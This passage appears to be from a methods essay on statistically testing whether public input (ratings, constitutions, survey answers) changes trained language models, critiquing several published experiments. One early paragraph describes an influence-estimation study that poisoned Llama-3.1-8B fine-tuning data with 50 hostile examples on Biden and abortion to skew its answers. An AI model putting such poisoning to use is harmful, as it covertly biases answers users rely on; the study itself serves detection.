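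The paper gives an example of why the average effect isn't enough. Suppose removing one training example always changes accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another changes it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so their average effects are equal. Someone who retrains once will see the first effect and probably miss the second, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best will care more about the second.

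To reduce the comparison to one number, *f-INE* matches it to the problem of distinguishing two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages that are $\mu$ apart. If a test has false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and misses the removal with probability $\beta$, then

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

If a behavioral score is roughly normal, with the same standard deviation between runs in both arms, $\mu$ is the effect divided by that standard deviation. In the power example, an effect of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3.2 give $\mu$ of about 1.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, even someone who knew both distributions perfectly would recognize the changed input from a single run only about a third of the time.

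Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the *f-INE* algorithm estimates it from one run. At intervals during training, it takes a random batch of examples that includes $S$ and another that doesn't, and calculates how closely each batch's gradient matches that of a test question. It then measures how well the two sets of values can be told apart. The algorithm requires access to the model's weights during training and relies on the assumptions that training consists of many similar steps, whose combined influence approaches the normal case, and that values from different steps are nearly independent. To reduce the dependence between steps, it trains a second model and subtracts that model's values.

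The researchers tested *f-INE* by adding 50 subtly hostile instruction examples about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, and did the same for abortion. The examples made the model's answers on both topics much more negative. When *f-INE* ranked the training data by influence, the top fifth contained more than 60 percent of the planted Biden examples, compared with 44 percent for a method called LESS. The *f-INE* scores also varied 64 percent less across three seeds.

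These results make *f-INE* promising for finding which contributions to examine, but it can't replace retraining. The model trains on $S$ throughout, so the method includes no run of a model trained without it. Planted hostility is also much easier to find than ordinary disagreement among members of the public, and each topic had only ten test questions.

### Comparing the change with the placebo arm

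Suppose arm B scores 4 points higher than arm A, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 7.5. A placebo arm, trained on a fresh sample of arm A's public, scores 2 points higher than arm A, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.5. Although only the first interval excludes zero, these results don't show that asking a different public changes the model more than asking the same public again. Arm B scores 2 points higher than the placebo arm, and if that comparison is equally precise, its interval also runs from −1.5 to 5.5.

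The developer should therefore estimate the difference between the changed arm and the placebo arm directly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, reports one such estimate, in which the treatment effect exceeded the placebo effect by 0.214 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.059 to 0.368).

However, even a significant difference from one placebo arm can establish only that these particular samples of people lead to different models, not that the publics they came from would. Training more models on the same samples doesn't fix this, because each arm still has only one sample of people.

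To support the broader claim, a developer can randomly split each public into five equal groups, carry each group's input through the whole procedure separately, and train one model per group with its own seed. This takes ten runs, the same number as training five models on each public's full input. Each unit in the analysis now includes its own sample of people, so a permutation test on the ten scores accounts for chance variation from both training and the selection of participants. The smallest possible p-value is still 0.008. However, each model learns from only a fifth of its public's input, which may weaken the effect. With a consensus rule, small groups will also produce less stable constitutions.

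### Correcting for many measures

If the input has no effect and the developer tests ten unrelated measures at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. The simplest protection is to name one main measure before training and base the main claim on it alone, whatever the others show. That measure then needs no correction for multiple tests.

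When several measures are equally important, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest of $g$ p-values with $0.05/g$, the next with $0.05/(g-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For example, if four measures have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two measures pass and the third fails. The Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05/4, would pass only the first.

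An exploratory search for side effects can use a looser standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $0.05i/g$, finds the largest $i$ for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and reports effects on the measures with the $i$ smallest p-values. In the example, it would report effects on three measures. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) stresses that independence between the p-values matters for the method's usual guarantee. Scores from the same runs often aren't independent, since one unusually cautious model can refuse more often, give shorter answers and use a different tone.

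With few runs, a permutation test may be unable to pass a correction for multiple measures, however large the effect. With ten measures, the first threshold in Holm's method is 0.005, but five runs per arm can't produce a p-value below 0.008. The developer would need six runs per arm, or nine pairs, so this is worth checking before training.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tests whether models pick up a teacher model's preferences, such as a favorite animal, from unrelated training data. It looks at whether the effect appears broadly, doesn't correct for the number of preferences tested, and warns against treating any single preference as a significant result. A developer could similarly report how many of 30 behaviors moved in the predicted direction, provided the report doesn't count them as 30 independent confirmations,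 since behaviors measured on the same runs share those runs' random variation.

### Testing for no meaningful effect

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that public input had no effect, because a small or noisy experiment will usually give one even if there is an effect. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the developer needs a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and an equivalence test. This test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is at least $\delta$ in either direction, whereas the usual test starts from the hypothesis of no effect. The developer can claim no meaningful effect only if the data rule out the equivalence test's starting hypothesis.

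The standard equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one in each direction, both at the 5 percent level. This is the same as calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for the effect and checking that all of it lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

*MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares a reduced form of LoRA with the full version using eight pairs of runs, and its results show how a test for a difference differs from a test for equivalence. The average difference was −0.08 points on a set of math problems and 0.30 points on a database task. An ordinary t-test gave nearly the same p-value for both, 0.753 and 0.771. But the math result was precise enough to establish equivalence within 1 point, while the database result established it only within 3 points, because its 90 percent interval ran from about −1.6 to 2.2 points.

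Few published claims meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none stated a margin in advance.

Knopov and Shvai recommend setting the margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. For public input, this might be the smallest change in balanced answers that would lead the developer to revise the constitution. The spread between seeds would be a poor margin, because noisier training would then make it easier to claim that the public had no influence. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval is also a mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from the data, but describes them only as bounds on the effects it can exclude.

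Establishing equivalence takes many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 3.2 points and there is no true effect, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence on a fixed set of prompts requires about 12 runs per arm for a margin of 4 points, 21 for 3 points and 46 for 2 points. A true effect of 2 points, still within the 4-point margin, would lower the chance with 12 runs per arm to about 42 percent.

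Knopov and Shvai's own research began with an experiment that compared two ways of training an image model, with only two runs each and an equivalence margin of 1 point. The difference was 0.6 points, but the 90 percent interval ran from −3.2 to 4.3. They later calculated that so small an experiment would have had about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence. They also warn that even five runs per procedure can easily miss a rare kind of failed run, which would make two procedures look more alike than they are.

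An effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. When Knopov and Shvai compared two training settings for the MultiBERTs on sentence sentiment classification, the difference was 0.84 points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference was clearly above zero and below a margin of 2 points, but the result was undecided for a margin of 1 point because the interval extends just past it.

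A developer who claims that the averages are equivalent should also report the prompt-by-prompt comparison described earlier. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points in accuracy, but 17.7 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong.

### Stating the result

Suppose a developer trains arm A on ratings from younger participants and arm B on ratings from older ones, with 12 runs per arm and unrelated seeds. Each model answers the same 400 political questions five times. Older participants favored balanced answers less, so the developer predicted a lower score in arm B and set a margin of 4 points before training. With a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, three possible results would look like this:

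| Difference, B minus A | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.2 points | −9.9 to −4.5 | −9.5 to −4.9 | Effect |
| −0.6 points | −3.3 to 2.1 | −2.9 to 1.7 | No meaningful effect |
| −2.1 points | −4.8 to 0.6 | −4.4 to 0.2 | Inconclusive |

If there was an effect, the developer could write:

> Training on older participants' ratings instead of younger participants' lowered the share of balanced answers by 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.9, p < 0.001, 12 runs per arm). The direction matches the prediction made before training. A placebo arm, trained on a second sample of younger participants, scored 1.1 points higher than the arm trained on the first sample (interval −1.6 to 3.8), and the older participants' arm scored 8.3 points lower than the placebo arm (interval 5.6 to 11.0). The estimate applies to these 400 questions and this base model. The study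 used only one sample of older participants, so another might give a different result.

The statement gives the number of runs rather than responses, and the size of the effect before its significance. It doesn't claim that older people in general would have this effect.

For a null result, the equivalence test carries the claim:

> Replacing younger participants' ratings with older participants' changed the share of balanced answers by less than the 4-point margin set before training (difference −0.6 points, 90% interval −2.9 to 1.7, 12 runs per arm). The experiment could detect a larger change, because reversing the ratings about balance lowered the score by 14 points (95% interval 11.3 to 16.7). The result is an average over these 400 questions, so it does not rule out changes on particular topics that cancel each other out. It also does not rule out effects smaller than 3 points.

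The inconclusive result is the easiest to misreport, because its p-value of about 0.12 invites the phrase "no significant effect." A more accurate version would be:

> The experiment did not settle whether older participants' ratings change the share of balanced answers. The estimated change was −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 4.8 points to a rise of 0.6. The data are compatible with no effect and with a drop larger than the 4-point margin. The scores of all 24 models are available for planning a larger experiment.

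With only two or three runs per arm, it may be better not to give a p-value. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, lists one method's accuracy changes under three seeds (+4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points) instead of combining them into a single p-value.

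## What the published experiments on collective input show

Researchers have published at least five experiments that train models on different people's input, or on constitutions derived from it, and compare the results. Huang and colleagues compared a constitution based on the American public's input with Anthropic's, and Ali and colleagues compared ratings from different demographic groups. The other three appeared in 2026. For *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells chose raters by lottery to match the US population. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues compared constitutions that a language model had extracted from people's comments and choices. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues fine-tuned models on German and Mexican survey answers.

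| Experiment | What differed between the arms | Base models | Samples of people per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The public's constitution or Anthropic's | 1 | One for the public, none for Anthropic |
| Ali and colleagues | Ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, White or Black participants | 7 | One |
| Sana and colleagues | A panel chosen by lottery, reweighted raters, or all raters | 3 | One |
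| Bell and colleagues | The source of the principles and the way of extracting them | 1 | One |
| da Silva and colleagues | German answers, Mexican answers, or no extra training | 6 | One |

The main results of all five experiments depend on a single sample of people per arm. The experiments differ much more in how well they deal with training noise.

### The public's constitution and Anthropic's

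In 2023, Huang and colleagues trained one "Public" model on the constitution from their 1,002 participants and one "Standard" model on Anthropic's own constitution. As a rough check on their training, they also tested Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product with the same architecture and pretraining data.

| Measure | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
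| GSM8K (school math) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo ratings come from people who talked with two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means they would choose the Standard model over the Public one about 53 percent of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "Harmfulness," but the text discusses it as harmlessness.) Huang and colleagues call the gap only just significant, but the evidence may be weaker than that. They collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models. If each comparison were a single choice, the standard error of the gap would be about 13 points. The published margins of error are smaller, probably because Huang and colleagues counted several choices from the same conversation as independent.

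The models differed most clearly on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model in all nine dimensions, which include age, religion and disability.

The experiment had good controls. The two constitutions contained the same number of ideas, and everything else about the training was identical, including the seeds. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and admitted that they had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution.

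They wrote that the controls would help ensure that any differences "could only be attributable to differences in the constitutions." This is right in the narrow sense that, if nothing else changed, the new constitution must have set off whatever followed. But reordering Anthropic's own principles might also have led to a different model because, as explained earlier, two arms in Constitutional AI soon train on different text even when they share seeds. Sharing seeds therefore can't establish that the bias fell because of the content of the public's principles.

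Sharing seeds can make a comparison noisier. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* used the same five seeds in every arm of its GPT-2 experiment. The seeds that raised the amplified arm's score the most tended to lower the attenuated arm's score the most, with a correlation of about −0.97 between the two arms. The difference between matched runs had a standard deviation of 0.12, but it would have been about 0.09 if the seeds had been unrelated. Two publics that push a model in opposite directions could produce the same pattern.

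The scores for Claude Instant are another reason for caution. The Standard model led Claude Instant in harmlessness by 22 points, the same as its lead over the Public model. Yet Claude Instant and the Standard model presumably had the same principles, because Anthropic uses the Standard constitution for its Claude models.

Something similar happened on BBQ, where the Public model was less biased than Claude Instant in only six of the nine dimensions. In the other three, Claude Instant must have been at least as unbiased as the Public model, which was less biased than the Standard model. So in those three dimensions, Claude Instant and the Standard model, which both used Anthropic's constitution, differed by at least as much as the Public and Standard models did. Gaps of this size can therefore appear without any change in public input. They don't measure training noise, though, because Huang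 and colleagues warn that Claude Instant has product features that make it a poor comparison.

### Nine results from one pair of models

The nine scores come from the same two models and probably share much of their noise, so a lower score in all nine dimensions is weaker evidence of an effect than nine independent results would be. If the constitution made no difference and the scores were independent, one model would score lower in all nine dimensions only one time in 256. Still assuming no effect, if the noise is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 between any two dimensions, this would happen one time in five.

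Such a correlation is likely because a model that tends to reply that it can't tell will look less biased on ambiguous questions about age, religion and disability alike. In the Greek study, changing only the seed made a model answer "unknown" far more often.

Huang and colleagues found a shift of this kind on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The Public model matched every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the Standard model did. They believe this happened because the Public model more often declined to give opinions, which would have lowered all the groups' scores together. Training several more models on each constitution would show whether the lower bias on BBQ also came from a tendency that one model acquired by chance.

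A prediction about one dimension would have been more convincing than a drop in bias across all nine. The public's constitution asks for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may explain the comparatively large drop in bias for disability. In a new experiment, researchers could predict this result and check whether the drop for disability exceeds the average drop in the other eight dimensions. This comparison would also cancel out any general tendency to avoid answering.

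The researchers' sample conversations suggest other hypotheses. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts designed to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. On political opinions, however, the Public model refused more often. Huang and colleagues attribute both patterns to the public's emphasis on objectivity. That is plausible, but because the same explanation can account for both more and fewer refusals, testing it requires predicting in advance whether refusals will rise or fall for each kind of question.

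The experiment compares the public's constitution with Anthropic's, a developer's text that draws on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Even with 20 models per arm, it would measure only the effect of replacing Anthropic's text with the public's. A company deciding whether to consult the public may well want to know that effect, but the result would not show that another public, or the same public with different opinions, would have produced a different model.

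People have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from this one pair of models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, cites the Public model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" as pointing toward more democratic alignment. Claiming equivalence requires a margin and several runs, and the claim of superiority depends mainly on BBQ. The experiment does show that Anthropic's training procedure can produce a usable model from a constitution written from public votes, with benchmark scores close to those of its counterpart, and that this particular model was less biased on BBQ.

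### Ratings from different groups

Ali and colleagues came closer to varying public input alone. All participants rated answers from the same pool of responses to questions about gender, and the researchers used DPO to train separate models on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven base models and combined the results. A language model scored both behaviors on scales from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Target behavior | Combined difference | p-value | p-value for the other behavior |
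|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | 0.880 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | 0.860 |

Ali and colleagues sensibly compared the models from each pair of groups on a behavior that the two groups had rated differently. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the harsher group's ratings scored better. For example, women had rated the answers as more toxic than men had, and the models trained on women's ratings were less toxic.

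The supplement mentions 17 fine-tuning runs and lists one general-knowledge score for each condition and base model. It gives no number of seeds, so each group apparently had one run per base model. This is less of a problem than it was for Huang and colleagues, because combining seven base models can account for training noise that nobody measured separately. For base model $i$, the difference between two groups' models is

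$$d_i = \Delta + S + a_i + t_i + e_i.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average effect of the groups' opinions, $S$ is the chance effect of which people were sampled, and $a_i$ is how much larger or smaller than average the effect is for this base model. The remaining terms are training noise from the two runs ($t_i$) and scoring noise from the limited number of responses ($e_i$).

Ali and colleagues combined the differences with a random-effects meta-analysis, a method from medicine for pooling several trials. It computes a weighted average,

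$$\hat{d} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance within a single model's results, and $\tau^2$ describes how much the seven differences vary beyond that. Ali and colleagues call $\tau^2$ the heterogeneity between models. With one run per group, it contains both $a_i$ and $t_i$, so training noise makes $\tau^2$ larger and widens the interval around the combined effect, as it should. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether two base models responded differently to the ratings or just had different luck in training.

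Seven differences give only a rough estimate of $\tau^2$, and the usual version of this method treats the estimate as exact. If the published p-values come from that version, replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom would raise them to about 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02. All three would still be below 0.05, but only barely after Holm's correction for three tests. The seven base models are also less varied than seven unrelated models would be. Three are versions of Llama 3, two are versions of Wizard-Vicuna, and all have at most 14 billion parameters.

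### What the general-knowledge scores reveal about noise

Ali and colleagues also tested every model on 1,000 MMLU questions to show how capable the base models were. The scores can also serve as a control, since ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness shouldn't change a model's accuracy on questions about history or science. The table shows the differences between the groups' models in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

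| Base model | Women minus men | Liberals minus conservatives | White minus Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.9 | +2.8 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-7B | +0.7 | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Guanaco-3B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| WizardVicuna-3B | +1.7 | +0.3 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.9 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| Average | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

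One might conclude from Qwen3-14B alone that training on liberals' ratings makes a model more knowledgeable, or from Wizard-Vicuna-7B alone that it does the opposite, but the differences nearly cancel when averaged over all seven base models. The two comparisons with the smallest average differences also have the largest effects on emotional awareness, so those effects are less likely to be general noise. Some of the scatter comes from the limited number of questions, and two of the base models score near 25 percent, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

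### One sample of raters for all seven models

Using more base models does not reduce $S$, because all seven were trained on ratings from the same participants. The study included 138 Black participants and 208 conservatives, and each person rated five answers. If these conservatives happened to give unusually high ratings for emotional awareness, all the models trained on their ratings would reflect that tendency, and the meta-analysis would include it in the effect of being conservative.

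The way Ali and colleagues chose their comparisons may make this worse. They looked for significant differences between groups across five kinds of rating, then trained models on the differences they found. Significant differences tend to be exaggerated, so the models may have learned from exaggerated ones.

A placebo arm for the comparison by ethnicity would need no new participants. The 748 White participants are enough for five separate groups of 138, the number of Black participants. If models trained on two of these groups differ in emotional awareness by about 0.01, the published difference of 0.046 would be hard to attribute to which participants were chosen. If they often differ by 0.04, the published difference would be weak evidence of an effect of ethnicity.

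Showing that the groups' opinions changed only the behavior they had rated requires an equivalence test. Ali and colleagues draw this conclusion from high p-values for the other behavior, and they set no equivalence margin. In a separate experiment, training on all participants' toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on ratings of emotional awareness. The two behaviors can therefore change together, and a small side effect of one group's ratings could easily have gone unnoticed.

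Given these limits, the study provides fairly good evidence that ratings from these particular groups led to different average behavior in small open models. It provides much weaker evidence about liberals, women or White people in general.

### Raters chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative group of raters would bring a model closer to what Americans want. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery from PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. Quotas made the panel match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion and three other characteristics. They then trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, either on the panel's preferences or on all raters' preferences. In another arm, they used all the raters but weighted each one by their probability of being selected in the lottery.

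The models were evaluated on 75 clauses from the public constitution that Huang and colleagues had collected. These clauses are a good measure because they came from a different group of people than the training data. The models trained on the panel ranked first, and those trained on weighted raters ranked above those trained on everyone equally. Six methods of turning individual judgments into a ranking gave this order, which shows that it doesn't depend on the method. The six results aren't separate replications, however, because each method ranked the same trained models.

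The panel's lead over the weighted raters is surprising. Sana and colleagues prove that the two training objectives are the same on average over the lottery:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

Here, $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s preferences, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the lottery selects rater $i$, $S$ is a panel, and $k$ is its size. The left side averages the loss over all possible panels, and the right side is the weighted loss. Both arms therefore represent the population equally well on average, so better representation doesn't explain why one beat the other.

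The panel model's lead might come from a smaller dataset that suited the training better, a lucky draw of 145 people, or training noise. A real advantage for panels is also possible, because the proof concerns the loss and not the behavior of the trained models. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several panels would reduce the variance, but they used one because a citizens' assembly has only one. If another panel from the same lottery produced a model that ranked below the weighted one, the lead would be weak evidence about lotteries.

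### Constitutions extracted from people's comments

Bell and colleagues used two methods to produce constitutions of ten principles each. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model guesses the principles behind people's choices between two answers. In the second method, which they call Grounded Constitutional AI, half the principles come from the reasons people gave for such choices and half from general statements about how AI should behave.

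The first constitution was mostly about style, such as clear paragraphs and detailed answers. The second also told the model to avoid harmful or false information and to act impartially. In a survey, 41 of 51 people said they would personally prefer the second. The survey only compared the texts, so the researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on each to compare their effects on behavior.

The grounded model scored 62.4 percent on MMLU and the other model 62.1 percent, and their bias scores on BBQ were nearly identical. But Bell and colleagues found large differences when they labeled the models' responses to 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful content.

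| Label | Grounded constitution | Inverse constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75% | 37% |
| Raises ethical considerations | 42% | 16% |
| Contains harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on each constitution used a single seed, 42, so this is again one pair of models. A single pair can still be informative when the effect is large and its direction is what the texts would lead us to expect. The 26-point gap in harmful suggestions has a standard error of about 6 points from the choice of prompts. In the safety tests by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness varied by at most 9 points among models that differed only in their seeds. Those tests used different models and requests, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it makes training noise an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The grading is a bigger concern because the description of the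 labeling doesn't mention blinding.

The cause of the gap is less clear, because the grounded constitution both drew on an additional source, people's general statements about AI, and used a different extraction method. Bell and colleagues found that people mentioned safety and fairness much more often in these statements than in their reasons for choosing between answers. The new source may therefore have mattered more than the new method, but testing this would require an experimental arm that changes only one of them.

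Extraction also adds noise. Clifford and colleagues had two language models extract constitutions from the same PRISM data. One constitution emphasized understanding the user's feelings and relationships, while the other emphasized practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Both predicted people's choices on new data with similar accuracy (65.7 and 66.0 percent), so predictive accuracy can't establish which constitution represents the public better. A placebo arm for this kind of experiment should repeat the extraction on the same comments and train on the resulting constitution.

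The experiment supports the conclusion that a constitution with principles about harm made this model less harmful than one mostly about style did. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from what people wanted.

### Fine-tuning toward Germany and Mexico

Da Silva and colleagues asked whether training a model on a country's survey answers makes it better at representing the people of that country. They fine-tuned each of six open models, with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, separately on German and Mexican answers from the World Values Survey. They gave the models descriptions of people of different ages, education levels and countries, and asked how these people would answer four questions that were not in the training data. The questions were about happiness, political views, religious attendance and trust.

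Their main measure, the Population Fidelity Score, combines three scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PFS} = (S_{\text{accuracy}} \times S_{\text{adaptability}} \times S_{\text{structure}})^{1/3}.$$

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers for each group are to the survey's. Adaptability measures whether the groups differ from one another as much as they do in the survey, and structure measures whether the groups that are similar or different in the survey are also similar or different in the model's answers. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a model that gives every group the country's average answer gets zero overall, however accurate that average is.

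| Training data | Average change in PFS, all groups | Average change in PFS, target country |
|---|---|---|
| German answers | −0.024 | −0.021 |
| Mexican answers | −0.014 | −0.010 |

The target country did better than the whole set of groups by only 0.003 in the German case and 0.004 in the Mexican one. Within each target country, the score rose in 18 of 48 comparisons. The comparisons cover four questions and two ways of obtaining the answers, so they come from only six fine-tuned models per country.

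The researchers repeated some measurements three times by sampling new answers from the same models, without retraining them. Even without training noise, the 95 percent interval for a single comparison within the target country was ±0.073 for Germany and ±0.110 for Mexico, several times the average changes. One model, Gemma-4-31B, improved by 0.371 on the happiness question within Germany after German fine-tuning. A developer who had tested only that model on that question could have reported that the fine-tuning was highly successful.

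Each comparison is between a fine-tuned model and its original version, so the result mixes the influence of German or Mexican opinions with the effect of fine-tuning on any survey answers. Fine-tuning seems to have made the models treat different groups more alike. The median adaptability score fell from 0.754 to 0.496 within Germany and from 0.616 to 0.421 within Mexico. Comparing the German and Mexican versions of each model on the same groups would cancel any effect the two kinds of training share and show more directly whether it matters whose answers the model learned from.

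Fine-tuning did shift the models' average answers, though not always in the intended direction. When the models wrote full answers, Mexican fine-tuning moved them 0.037 closer to the average Mexican answer, while German fine-tuning moved them 0.087 further from the average German one. The study found no consistent improvement in representing either population. This doesn't rule out that survey answers can help, since the researchers used English for both countries and tested the models only on questions outside the training data.

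### Consultations without a retraining test

OpenAI's announcement of its collective alignment work does not compare models trained with and without the changes based on public input. Its evidence concerns the Model Spec. The company had a reasoning model use the Spec to rank the same answers that participants ranked, and the model's rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time. In one procedure, the company also generated possible changes to the Spec and kept those that increased this agreement.

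This tests whether a new wording changes how a model applies the document when given the text. It can't show whether a model trained on the new wording would behave differently with users. OpenAI notes that the results can depend on which model does the ranking, and that checking whether a general change reflects people's views would require asking them again about the change and its effects on model behavior.

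In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues propose a process for revising a national AI constitution over time and test it by simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75 percent of the seats on the deciding committee went to people with good intentions. They explicitly assume that a developer can train a model to follow the finished document. Their result concerns protecting the text from manipulation and doesn't show whether the public's revisions would change the model.

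### Repeating the choice of people

Of the experiments described here, Liu and colleagues' work on political survey answers comes closest to having enough runs, with three seeds for each mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. But it used each party's majority answers, so it can't show how much the result would change if a different few hundred people were sampled.

Researchers could test that without new recruitment by using the PRISM data and the lottery of Sana and colleagues. They could draw five panels by lottery and five random groups of 145 people from the full set of raters, train one small model on each with its own seed, and compare the ten scores with a permutation test. The groups would share some members because they all come from the same raters, so the scores would probably vary less than with newly recruited groups. OpenAI has also published the rankings from its roughly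 1,000 participants, which researchers could divide into separate groups in the same way.
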